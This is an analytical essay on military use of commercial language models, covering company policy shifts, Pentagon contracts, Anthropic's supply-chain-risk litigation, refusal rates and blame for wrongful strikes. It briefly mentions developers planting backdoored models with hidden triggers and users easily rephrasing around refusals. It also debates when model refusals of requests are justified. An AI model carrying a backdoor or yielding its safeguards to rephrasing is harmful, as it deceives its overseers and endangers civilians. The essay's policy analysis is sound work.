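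Anthropic then described its first exceptions, which let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering human trafficking or sabotage, or warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Anthropic kept its ban on using Claude to design or use weapons. The exceptions covered only models that it rated ASL-2, a level in its safety policy for models it doesn't think pose a serious risk of catastrophe. That rating concerns dangers such as help with biological weapons, and doesn't measure how reliably a model can identify targets.

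Using Claude to warn of a coming war is easy to defend, but armies also use intelligence analysis to find targets. An analyst could use the same summary of intercepts to alert a diplomat or to add a building to a target list. No one can tell whether the ban on weapons use applies without tracking where the summary goes.

On 7 November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that American intelligence and defence agencies would get access to Claude in Palantir's software, through Amazon's cloud. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) quotes the tasks they listed, which were as broad as processing large amounts of data and identifying patterns. By February 2026, Dario Amodei was also listing operational planning among Claude's military uses, in a statement quoted in Futrelle's *Garbage In, Carnage Out* (2026).

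Futrelle argues that Anthropic eagerly sought military work and that the bombing of Iran was what it had signed up for. The first claim is well supported, since Amodei said the company had "worked proactively" to supply the Pentagon. The second is harder to judge because the contract terms are largely secret. Futrelle also blames the Claude–Palantir combination for the deaths at Minab, which goes beyond the public evidence.

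Anthropic's public rules were a poor guide to how the military used Claude. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) is dated 16 March 2026, about two weeks into the war on Iran. It still gave foreign intelligence analysis as its only example of an exception, kept the weapons ban and allowed exceptions only for ASL-2 models. By then, people familiar with Maven had told reporters that the system, which included Claude, was helping to rank targets. The Pentagon's contract presumably had separate terms. A new usage policy with provisions on weapons development takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

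### Meta, Anduril and Google's weapons pledge

Meta's licence for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, had banned military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defence and security agencies and their contractors. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* lists 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, and uses such as logistics, cybersecurity and tracing terrorists' money. Defense Llama, the version fine-tuned by Scale AI, went beyond these uses and could help plan military operations and analyse an enemy's vulnerabilities. Meta's *Our Open Source Approach* (2025) defends open models as essential to American leadership in innovation, the economy and national security. The old ban had also been hard to enforce, because Meta can't see what people do with a model on their own computers.

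In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, on defending American forces against drones. Shooting down a drone needn't kill anyone, so OpenAI could present the work as consistent with its ban on harming people. But OpenAI's 2026 principles reject drawing the line between offence and defence, because people can describe the same operation as either. For example, bombing a warehouse that stores rockets would protect the towns those rockets might hit.

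In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google pledged not to pursue technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" (quoted in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). Google dropped this weapons pledge in February 2025, and its executives gave much the same reason as OpenAI, that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI.

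Google's old pledge probably allowed more military use than people generally assume. Injuring people isn't the principal purpose of a general-purpose model, so Google could have sold one to the Pentagon for paperwork. Setting the model up to draft target files would have been much harder to reconcile with the pledge, which also ruled out technologies whose "implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury. Removing the pledge therefore mattered most for the uses most directly involved in strikes.

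### The contracts of July 2025

The Intercept sued the government for the contract papers and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. These prototypes became the basis of the tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

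All four companies agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best models, comment on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of future models and take part in simulated crises. In return, the Pentagon could share test data and briefings on its missions. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". The Pentagon hoped this exchange would help refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

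These terms make it harder for a supplier to claim ignorance. The seller of a translation service in Gaza might not have known what its customer was translating, but a company that gets briefings on military missions knows roughly what its model is for. The exchange could also make the models safer, because engineers might hear about the mistakes that officers find. The published papers don't show whether this has happened, and Amodei didn't know about Claude's role at Minab, which suggests that companies don't receive information about individual strikes.

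Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers show engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on surveillance, targeting and killing. The published extracts support her claim of close cooperation. They refer to "warfighting" and autonomous systems but do not describe a targeting tool, though the redacted passages may.

OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February 2026 allows the company's engineers to work alongside troops, including at the combatant commands that run American operations. Its section on system oversight is fully redacted, and the documents released so far for Google and xAI contain no such section. In two other papers, OpenAI was asked to minimise how often its model refuses military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon say these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such clause. The Intercept discloses that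 it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Khlaaf objects that a company has a conflict of interest when it forecasts the risks of its own products. She is right about the incentive, because the company could lose its next contract if its forecast is pessimistic. But developers also know about faults that outsiders would take months to find, so the Pentagon should ask for their forecasts and have an independent reviewer check them.

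### Money and competition

The companies' public explanations rarely mention money. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) examined nine AI firms that had received recent Pentagon awards or owned large stakes in recipients. Together they had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for defence work in the last fiscal year. Their spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. A financial motive is a good reason to want evidence for the argument about democracy beyond the companies' word, though it doesn't make the argument false.

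Competition may also have played a part. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that some OpenAI employees wanted the company to supply the military so that xAI's Grok wouldn't gain an advantage. Every developer can reason that its own chatbot is better or safer than its rivals', and that the military will use one of them regardless. If they all reason this way, all the bans will disappear, even if every company would have preferred them to stay.

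### Do employees and users have a complaint?

A company can change its policy without wronging anyone, but people have a complaint if they gave something because of the old policy and can't take it back. An engineer who joined Google because of the 2018 pledge could resign in 2025, but she couldn't remove her work from Google's models. Google paid her and probably never promised her in writing that the pledge would last. Still, a company that benefits from a public pledge when recruiting people owes them at least a warning and a hearing before dropping it.

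OpenAI seems to have moved closer to that standard. It deleted its ban in 2024 without an announcement. But according to Albergotti, it spent months considering whether employees would accept ChatGPT on a Pentagon platform before putting it there in February 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) also describes listening sessions held across the company while it drafted its new principles.

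The anonymous blog Daily AI Bites, a weak source, reports that more than 600 Google employees demanded in spring 2026 that the company reject a deal for classified work. It says that many of them worked at Google's research laboratory DeepMind, and that the BBC saw their letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google went ahead, and DW lists it among seven companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon.

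The signatories made up well under 1 per cent of Google's staff, and employees who disagree with them may be just as sincere. The signatories' objections don't prove that military use is wrong. But people who build a model know its faults, so if they object because it makes too many mistakes, the Pentagon should treat that as evidence about the model's reliability.

Users have a weaker complaint. Someone who used ChatGPT in 2023, when OpenAI publicly banned military use, may have helped train later models unless she opted out. She could fairly object that the company collected her conversations under one set of rules and used them under another. But the ban was a rule for customers, and OpenAI hadn't promised her that it would never change. The company could largely have met her objection by telling users about the change and reminding them how to opt out.

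### Personal data and consent

Developers also train models on text by people who have never used a chatbot. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that this text contains personal information scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. Information about where people go and whom they know helps companies choose advertisements, and it can also help an army choose targets. Models retain some of this personal information, and an attacker can recover parts of it by querying the model enough times. Attempts to make a model "unlearn" someone's data can also help an attacker reconstruct it. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore see commercial models as a link between personal data and target lists.

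Their main concern is national security, because an enemy could use such a model against citizens of the country that built it. They also warn that a government could use models trained on brokers' data to learn things it would otherwise need a warrant to find out. They recommend keeping personal information out of training data and limiting the purposes for which companies may share it.

In the warehouse case, the model would work mostly from documents that analysts gave it, so its ability to draw conclusions from new material matters more than anything it has memorised. In Anthropic's tests, models used some people's posts to work out roughly where they lived. Removing personal data from training would protect some people from exposure, but it wouldn't necessarily remove that ability.

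The objection from consent would apply even if the model revealed nothing about anyone. People wrote recipes, forum posts and repair guides that now help an army to kill, and nobody asked their permission. One reply is that each person contributed almost nothing. Someone who wrote a million of the 15 trillion tokens in a training set contributed one part in 15 million. Taxpayers also pay tiny shares of wars they oppose, but they can vote against the government that wages those wars. A woman in southern Iran who posted on a local forum has no vote in American elections, and her posts may help a model translate calls in her dialect from her own street. Her complaint is much stronger than an American blogger's, though she contributed no more.

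Another reply is that the text was public. Intelligence officers have always read foreign newspapers, and an army wrongs nobody by learning Persian from published novels. This argument is convincing for grammar and vocabulary, but less so for a home address that someone else posted or records that a broker sold.

Developers didn't ask the people whose data trained their models before selling coding assistants either, so the lack of consent began before any military contract. Military use makes it more serious, since many people who don't mind helping a stranger write software would mind helping to choose a bombing target. The objection applies mostly to general-purpose models, because an army can train a lorry detector on its own aerial photographs. But a purpose-built model can violate consent more seriously, as Unit 8200's did when it was trained on intercepted private calls.

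### Democratic defence and the history of dual use

The companies' best answer to the charge that they betrayed their promises is that circumstances can make an old promise wrong to keep. OpenAI argues that democracies shouldn't have to do without AI while adversaries use it with less regard for rights. If that is true, staff and users may have to accept some uses they dislike. But a company that appeals to democratic accountability has little excuse for changing its rules quietly. OpenAI's argument is also stronger for early warning and drone defence than for using any particular model to rank buildings as targets.

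Defenders can also point out that defence money paid for the foundations of computing and the internet, and that early Silicon Valley firms relied partly on military contracts, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounts. The region's distaste for such work began with the Vietnam War and deepened with the war in Iraq and the 2013 revelations about government spying. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, criticises a generation of founders for building photo-sharing apps when they could have been helping to defend their country.

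This history shows that the pledges were less traditional than they may have seemed. It doesn't resolve the complaint about broken expectations, because engineers on a DARPA project knew the military was funding their work. Much of the technology also passed from military to civilian use, where mistakes usually do less harm. A model that moves from civilian to military use needs to meet a higher standard of accuracy than its developers had in mind.

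### Had the models become more reliable?

In November 2023 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said that most AI tools then available weren't "technically mature enough" to comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles. Two months later OpenAI removed its ban on military use, and none of the reasons it gave concerned accuracy. Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage restrictions in June 2024 without giving any error rates.

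The models' unreliability may not have mattered much at first. Fortune (2024) reported that the military's work with generative AI appeared to consist largely of small projects and tests, and that much defence AI work involved ordinary office tasks. A model that is too unreliable for targeting may still be good at summarising purchasing rules. But the permitted uses then widened to operational planning and, in OpenAI's case, possibly targeting, and evidence that a model could do office tasks did little to justify these uses.

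The models improved, but much of the measured gain came after the companies signed their Pentagon contracts in July 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus, released that August, led Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall at launch with barely more right answers than wrong ones, and the large gains on that test came later. The test uses general questions answered from memory, so it gives only a rough idea of how well the models would have handled target files.

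Developers have since begun to treat reliability as a condition of military use. Anthropic's criteria for government exceptions include whether its models suit the proposed use. In its February 2026 statement, Anthropic refused to permit uses beyond what current technology can "safely and reliably do", and Amodei applied this limit to fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI's principles require AI to be reliable enough for its purpose. These conditions are sensible, but neither company seems to have published results showing that its models meet them for targeting support.

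The Pentagon may not know how well the systems work either. Its test office has faced cuts, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, questions whether the department can get enough data about companies' proprietary systems to monitor their performance.

Developers could provide some of this evidence without revealing secrets. Before permitting a new military use, a company could test the model on invented files, as Roig did with documents about made-up facts, and publish the number of errors. Employees and the public could then see whether the model had improved before the company relaxed its rules, though an army would still need to test its own complete system.

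## Who should set the limits on military use, the developer or the state?

Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for many purposes, but always with some limits. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "any lawful use", a contract term that lets a military customer use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic refused to drop two of its limits, and by March 2026 the Pentagon had banned the company's products.

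### From a contract dispute to a ban

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than Anthropic's public one and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

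When the two sides discussed putting Claude on another Pentagon platform, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services, ordering that each include "any lawful use". Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael kept exchanging draft wording by email.

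At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

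At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal letter arrived on 4 March and was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. That morning, Michael had emailed him a new draft with the comment "I think we are very close here".

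### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that permits "all lawful purposes". It also lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions.

The published contract wording on weapons is narrower than the red line. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it doesn't forbid this use where no rule requires human control. OpenAI says the contract ties the Pentagon to the rules as they stand today, but the quoted text gives a date only for Directive 3000.09, cited for its testing requirements, and not for "Department policy" in general.

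OpenAI puts more weight on technical protection. Its models run only in the cloud, where the company runs its own safety software and can check for banned uses, and its engineers with security clearances work with the government. A drone that must keep choosing targets after the enemy jams its radio can't depend on a model in a data centre. The cloud requirement is therefore an obstacle to some autonomous weapons, but a cloud model can still rank targets for an officer to approve.

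On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including through personal data the government buys. Amodei had cited such purchases as an example of surveillance that is legal only because the law hasn't caught up. OpenAI therefore seems to have won wording close to one of the limits for which the Pentagon had punished Anthropic. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had published only snippets of the contract, so outsiders couldn't verify its claims. OpenAI also told the government it opposed the designation of Anthropic, and asked it to offer every AI developer the same terms.

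### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and misused a law about sabotage by adversaries.

The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. According to undisputed evidence in Lin's order, the company can't access, change or shut down a deployed model, and can't see what the military asks it. Anthropic's two limits were only terms in a contract, so the company couldn't enforce them by technical means. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it couldn't trust the company.

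The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a financial risk to one company against judges managing the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". They held that the law depends on the company's conduct, whatever its motives.

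The courts' views of the risk differ partly over when a supplier could interfere. A company that can't change a deployed model could still train the next one to behave differently. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, and that the government's record didn't explain why such tests wouldn't be enough. Tests might miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger phrase, but any developer could plant one, including those that accepted the "any lawful use" clause.

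Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the full court still hadn't decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

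Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy a model on terms it dislikes. Lin wrote in March that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The courts disagree about whether the government may also label Anthropic a risk.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as worrying at the appeal hearing in May that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". Both judges later voted for the Pentagon, but their description fits the models that replaced Claude just as well. If unpredictability is a good reason to keep a supplier out of military systems, it is also a good reason to doubt any such model that helps choose targets.

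### The case for the state

One argument for letting the state set the limits is that voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, but not the head of a software company. Courts and Congress can also question a defence secretary, at least in principle. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes this argument. It says that decisions about the conduct of war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier has no wish to sabotage anything.

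Suppose soldiers find a rocket launcher that will fire in ten minutes, but their contract requires a call to the developer before they can use its model against the launcher. The delay could kill people in the town where the rockets land. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond the usage limits, but an exception that depends on a phone call would be dangerous whoever proposed it.

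The argument applies whether or not Anthropic's particular limits are good. If one company is allowed to restrict a war for humane reasons, another could restrict one because its owner dislikes an ally or does business with the enemy. Some critics of military AI share this concern. Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that private corporations were gaining power over decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations".

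The weakest part of the state's case is its reliance on the word "lawful". Government lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policies. Whether a use is lawful also depends on facts about the model. Relying on a model that often mistakes one building for another may breach the duty to take precautions, even if no rule mentions language models. The developer may know about that fault before the lawyers do.

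Anthropic also probably did not have a veto. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and a company's refusal to sell is not a veto if the customer can buy elsewhere. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon switch. The danger to soldiers came mainly from the Pentagon's dependence on a single model, which took months to replace. An army can reduce that danger without requiring every company to accept every lawful use. It can keep a second supplier ready and require long notice before any company withdraws.

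### What a developer can reasonably refuse

Anthropic's main reason for its limit on fully autonomous weapons was that current models aren't reliable enough to power them. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. He also argued that the weapons need oversight that doesn't yet exist. His objection to mass domestic surveillance was mostly moral, though Anthropic also warned in the negotiations that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

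If Claude stopped making mistakes, most of the case against letting it control a weapon would disappear. But the case against using it for surveillance would grow stronger, because a more accurate model could assemble a fuller picture of each person's life.

The reliability argument gives a developer a strong reason to refuse. A crane maker that rates its crane for ten tonnes may decline to supply it for a fifteen-tonne load without interfering in the builder's business. The Pentagon could reply that it understands and accepts the danger. That would be a good answer if only its own people were at risk, but civilians near the target would bear much of the risk without having accepted it.

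A developer that defends its limits on technical grounds should show its evidence. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its limits came from knowing how its models behave and fail, and independent testers can check that sort of claim. If they found that a model made fewer mistakes than the developer assumed when it set a limit, the developer should reconsider that limit. Without tests, a company could present a moral or commercial objection as a technical one, and the customer would have no way to tell.

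A developer doesn't need test results to refuse on moral grounds. People may decline to take part in what they think is wrong, and it would be strange if they lost that freedom by forming a company. But this freedom covers the company's own conduct, and gives it much less authority over how an army uses something it has already bought, especially in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's refusal was mostly about its own conduct, which is easier to defend. Its two limits had been in the Pentagon's terms from the start, and the company proposed to keep them rather than add new ones.

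An Anthropic executive's questions about Claude's use in an overseas operation, apparently the Maduro raid, are harder to judge. The Pentagon later cited them as grounds for distrust. According to Lin's order, the record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance, the law or something else. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to Claude's use in the operation. A supplier should be able to ask such questions, because otherwise it may not learn that its product is failing. But a commander in the middle of a war may wonder whether the supplier is about to withdraw.

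### Targets that a person approves

Anthropic's limits allowed Claude to help choose targets as long as a person approved each strike. Amodei called partly autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and defined fully autonomous ones as those that take people "out of the loop entirely". A model could draft the warehouse file, rank the building above forty others and recommend a bomb without breaching either of Anthropic's limits.

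Anthropic's terms would have forbidden a weapon that acts on a model's output alone but allowed one whose targets a person reviews first. Whether that is a sensible place to draw the line depends on how many of the model's mistakes the reviewer catches. Suppose a model wrongly identifies 5 of every 100 buildings as military. The autonomous weapon would hit all five. A careful reviewer who catches four of the mistakes would leave one wrongful strike, while a hurried one who catches a tenth of them would leave 4.5 on average. The terms would have allowed the hurried review, although it does almost as much harm as the autonomous weapon.

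Anthropic's reliability argument applies to more uses than its limits covered. If a model is too unreliable to select targets alone, it is safe in a targeting cell only to the extent that people catch its mistakes. A limit based on reliability would therefore have to set conditions on human review, such as a minimum share of planted errors that reviewers must catch. Anthropic's limits did not include such conditions, and OpenAI's published terms don't either.

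Anthropic also reportedly bid for a Pentagon drone-swarm project. If so, it is harder to describe the company's dispute with the government as a refusal to take any part in weapons work. A bid wouldn't by itself show that the company was insincere, since its stated position allowed for partly autonomous weapons and for research on fully autonomous ones.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

Models can also decline individual requests, even when the contract permits them. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, September 2026) described a contract document that the outlet had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The document required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", which it defined as models that are designed for national security uses and "have minimal refusal rates". It didn't specify which requests the models should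 stop refusing.

OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that this became part of their agreement. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, and that the company had rejected the wording and never agreed to it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The Pentagon's denial is weaker, because it would still be true if an earlier contract, since replaced, had contained the phrase.

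The government's handling of the document makes the denials harder to assess. The Intercept asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said it wasn't the final version and that the correct one would follow. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded contract with the same version number. The agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but its text is entirely blacked out.

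The denials may well be true, since drafts sometimes get misfiled. Publishing the blacked-out section would settle most of the matter. For now, the document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI promised one.

Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. OpenAI says it doesn't supply the Pentagon with models that have their guardrails turned off. A low refusal rate can also be reasonable to want. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. A military doctor who asks about nerve-agent injuries also needs an answer.

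Part of the danger is how the Pentagon counts refusals. If an analyst asks who occupies the east half of the warehouse and the documents don't mention it, the right answer is "I don't know". A crude measure might count that answer as a refusal, and training a model to lower the count would then encourage fabrication, as ordinary exam scoring does. A contract that asks for fewer refusals should therefore not count honest admissions of ignorance as refusals.

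### Is a refusal a useful safeguard?

A model that declines to mark a hospital for bombing may prevent a crime, or at least make somebody pause. But refusals are unreliable as a general safeguard. As the Vals AI tests showed, users can easily overcome many of them, and a refusal may come too late. A model also can't refuse a harmful request if it doesn't recognise the harm. A request to summarise three reports about a warehouse looks harmless, even if the summary later leads to the warehouse being bombed.

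Refusals can also become a nuisance. Suppose staff make 1,000 requests, 10 of them for something unlawful, and a model refuses 8 of those 10 and 5 per cent of the rest. Only 8 of its roughly 58 refusals, or about one in seven, would be justified. Staff would soon learn to rephrase any request the model declined, and some of the 8 unlawful requests would then get through.

An army could get more value from the same judgement by using it as a warning. The model would still complete the task, but it would attach its objection and send a copy to a legal adviser. Accountable people would make the decision, and soldiers wouldn't lose a tool halfway through an operation. The adviser would review 58 requests instead of 1,000. Two unlawful requests would still pass unnoticed, so this could only supplement ordinary legal review. It also wouldn't suit requests that are always unlawful, such as help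 in planning a massacre, because a developer has good reason to want its model to refuse them.

### Rules made in public

Neither contracts nor refusals give the public much say. The contracts are largely secret, each covers one company, and either side can renegotiate them. A company that sets limits also risks losing business to rivals, as Anthropic found when OpenAI signed a contract on the day of the ban. A law would apply to every supplier. According to CNA, Amodei has called for regulation of all American companies that build the most advanced models, while the Trump administration favours a pro-growth approach.

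Congress could settle some of this in its annual defence legislation, if the Senate committee's more detailed rules survive. The Pentagon can't amend a statute by itself, though it can amend its own directive on autonomous weapons. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* also mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Reporting could help with mistakes that developers never hear about, such as the "payment" mistranslation in Gaza, if military users told the supplier what had gone wrong.

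Most international proposals concern weapons that fire without a person deciding to. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. Article 36, a British advocacy group, wants similar rules for systems that apply force when their sensors detect a match for a target profile. A language model that writes a target file for an officer would fall outside the core of both proposals. The Red Cross has separately argued that decision-support software should assist human judgement in war, not replace it. That principle applies more directly to such a model but is harder to turn into a testable rule.

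States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already bans blinding lasers. Negotiators were due to report to its review conference in November 2026. Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. The talks are also limited to lethal autonomous weapons, so even an ambitious agreement might not apply to most of Maven's work.

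A national law on decision support could require the military to test a model on each targeting task it performs, publish the acceptable failure rate where secrecy allows, and measure how many of the model's errors military reviewers catch. Developers would have to disclose known faults, and could decline to supply a model for a task it had failed. The military would still choose its targets and suppliers within those rules.

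Such a law would also have weaknesses. Congress moves slowly, and a rule written for one generation of models may not suit the next, so the law should specify the required evidence but allow the test methods to be updated. Lawmakers would also depend on the Pentagon for much of their information about how well the tools work. Independent testers with access to classified results could reduce that dependence, but only if the Pentagon couldn't dismiss them or cut their staff.

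## Who answers for a wrongful strike?

An army can follow every rule on military AI and still bomb the wrong building. Somebody then has to explain what happened, and perhaps pay compensation or go to prison.

Suppose the rocket parts left the warehouse a year ago and the food charity now occupies the whole building. The army's software gives a language model 240 pages about the site, including an aid agency's warning that only the charity remains. The model writes a one-page summary that leaves out the warning. An analyst with 40 files to finish accepts the summary, a commander approves the strike, and 14 charity workers die.

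### What each party knew and could have done

Suppose also that the people involved knew the following.

| Party | Knew | Controlled | Could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | In tests, the model left out relevant passages from 6% of long files | Training, and what it told customers | Warned the army directly |
| Software integrator | The 6% figure, from a technical document | Which pages the model received and what users saw | Split long files, or listed the documents the summary didn't use |
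| Data owner (an intelligence agency) | The charity had moved in | The target database | Corrected the building's entry |
| Analyst | She hadn't opened the sources | Whether the summary went further | Searched for the address |
| Commander | The file relied on a summary | Whether and when to strike | Asked who had last checked the building |
| State | Nobody had tested the complete system | Purchasing, staffing and pace | Tested it, or added reviewers |

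Any one of the six could probably have prevented the deaths. Giving each a sixth of the blame would therefore be a mistake, because the shares don't have to add up to one.

Each can also point to somebody else. The developer disclosed the figure to the integrator and never saw the army's files. The integrator's contract makes the government responsible for the data, much as Palantir said after Minab. The agency had recorded the charity's move, and nobody asked it about the strike. The analyst followed her unit's procedure, and the commander used approved software and trained staff. The state says it is investigating and the details are secret. All these statements could be true, but outsiders can't compare them without seeing the contracts and the target file.

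### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Philosophers first worried that nobody would be to blame for a wrongful strike. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) imagines an aircraft that chooses its own targets and deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow starts from the principle that a war can be just only if people can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, because otherwise, he argues, we treat our enemies like vermin.

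Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible. If the programmers weren't negligent, they aren't to blame, because a machine that learns from experience may do things they could neither predict nor control. It would be unfair to punish the commander, because he didn't choose the target. Nobody can punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but don't understand them well enough to bear the blame.

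In the Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), the philosopher Michael Robillard replies that there are "no killer robots, just us". On this view, we should look for the human decisions behind what the machine did.

Sparrow's argument doesn't fit the warehouse case well. He accepts that if a machine has little autonomy, any responsibility for the outcome falls on the person who put it in that position. A model that summarises a file on request has little autonomy, but several people helped put it in that position. This leaves too many candidates for blame, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

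### Does the person who approves the strike deserve the blame?

Sparrow thought a version of his problem would arise even if a person made the final decision. He described a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe, and asked whether we could still blame the pilot if an icon was wrong. The analyst relies on the summary much as the pilot relies on the icons, but she has time to open a document, while the pilot may have only seconds.

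Later writers have looked at decision-support systems more closely. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that time pressure and opaque software can leave people in charge only in name. *Transcending weapon systems* (2024), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law and policy blog, warns that peer pressure and loss of skill could undermine soldiers' moral responsibility. Wood and colleagues cite the political theorist Elke Schwarz, among others, for the concern that such tools weaken people's ability to "meaningfully control" military systems. These are reasons to shift some of the blame from the analyst to whoever gave her forty files.

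In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson imagines someone who must hold down a button while a ship's defences engage 1,000 incoming threats in five seconds. She is formally in control but can't judge any single target, and Simpson thinks it would be exploitative to hold her liable for a mistake.

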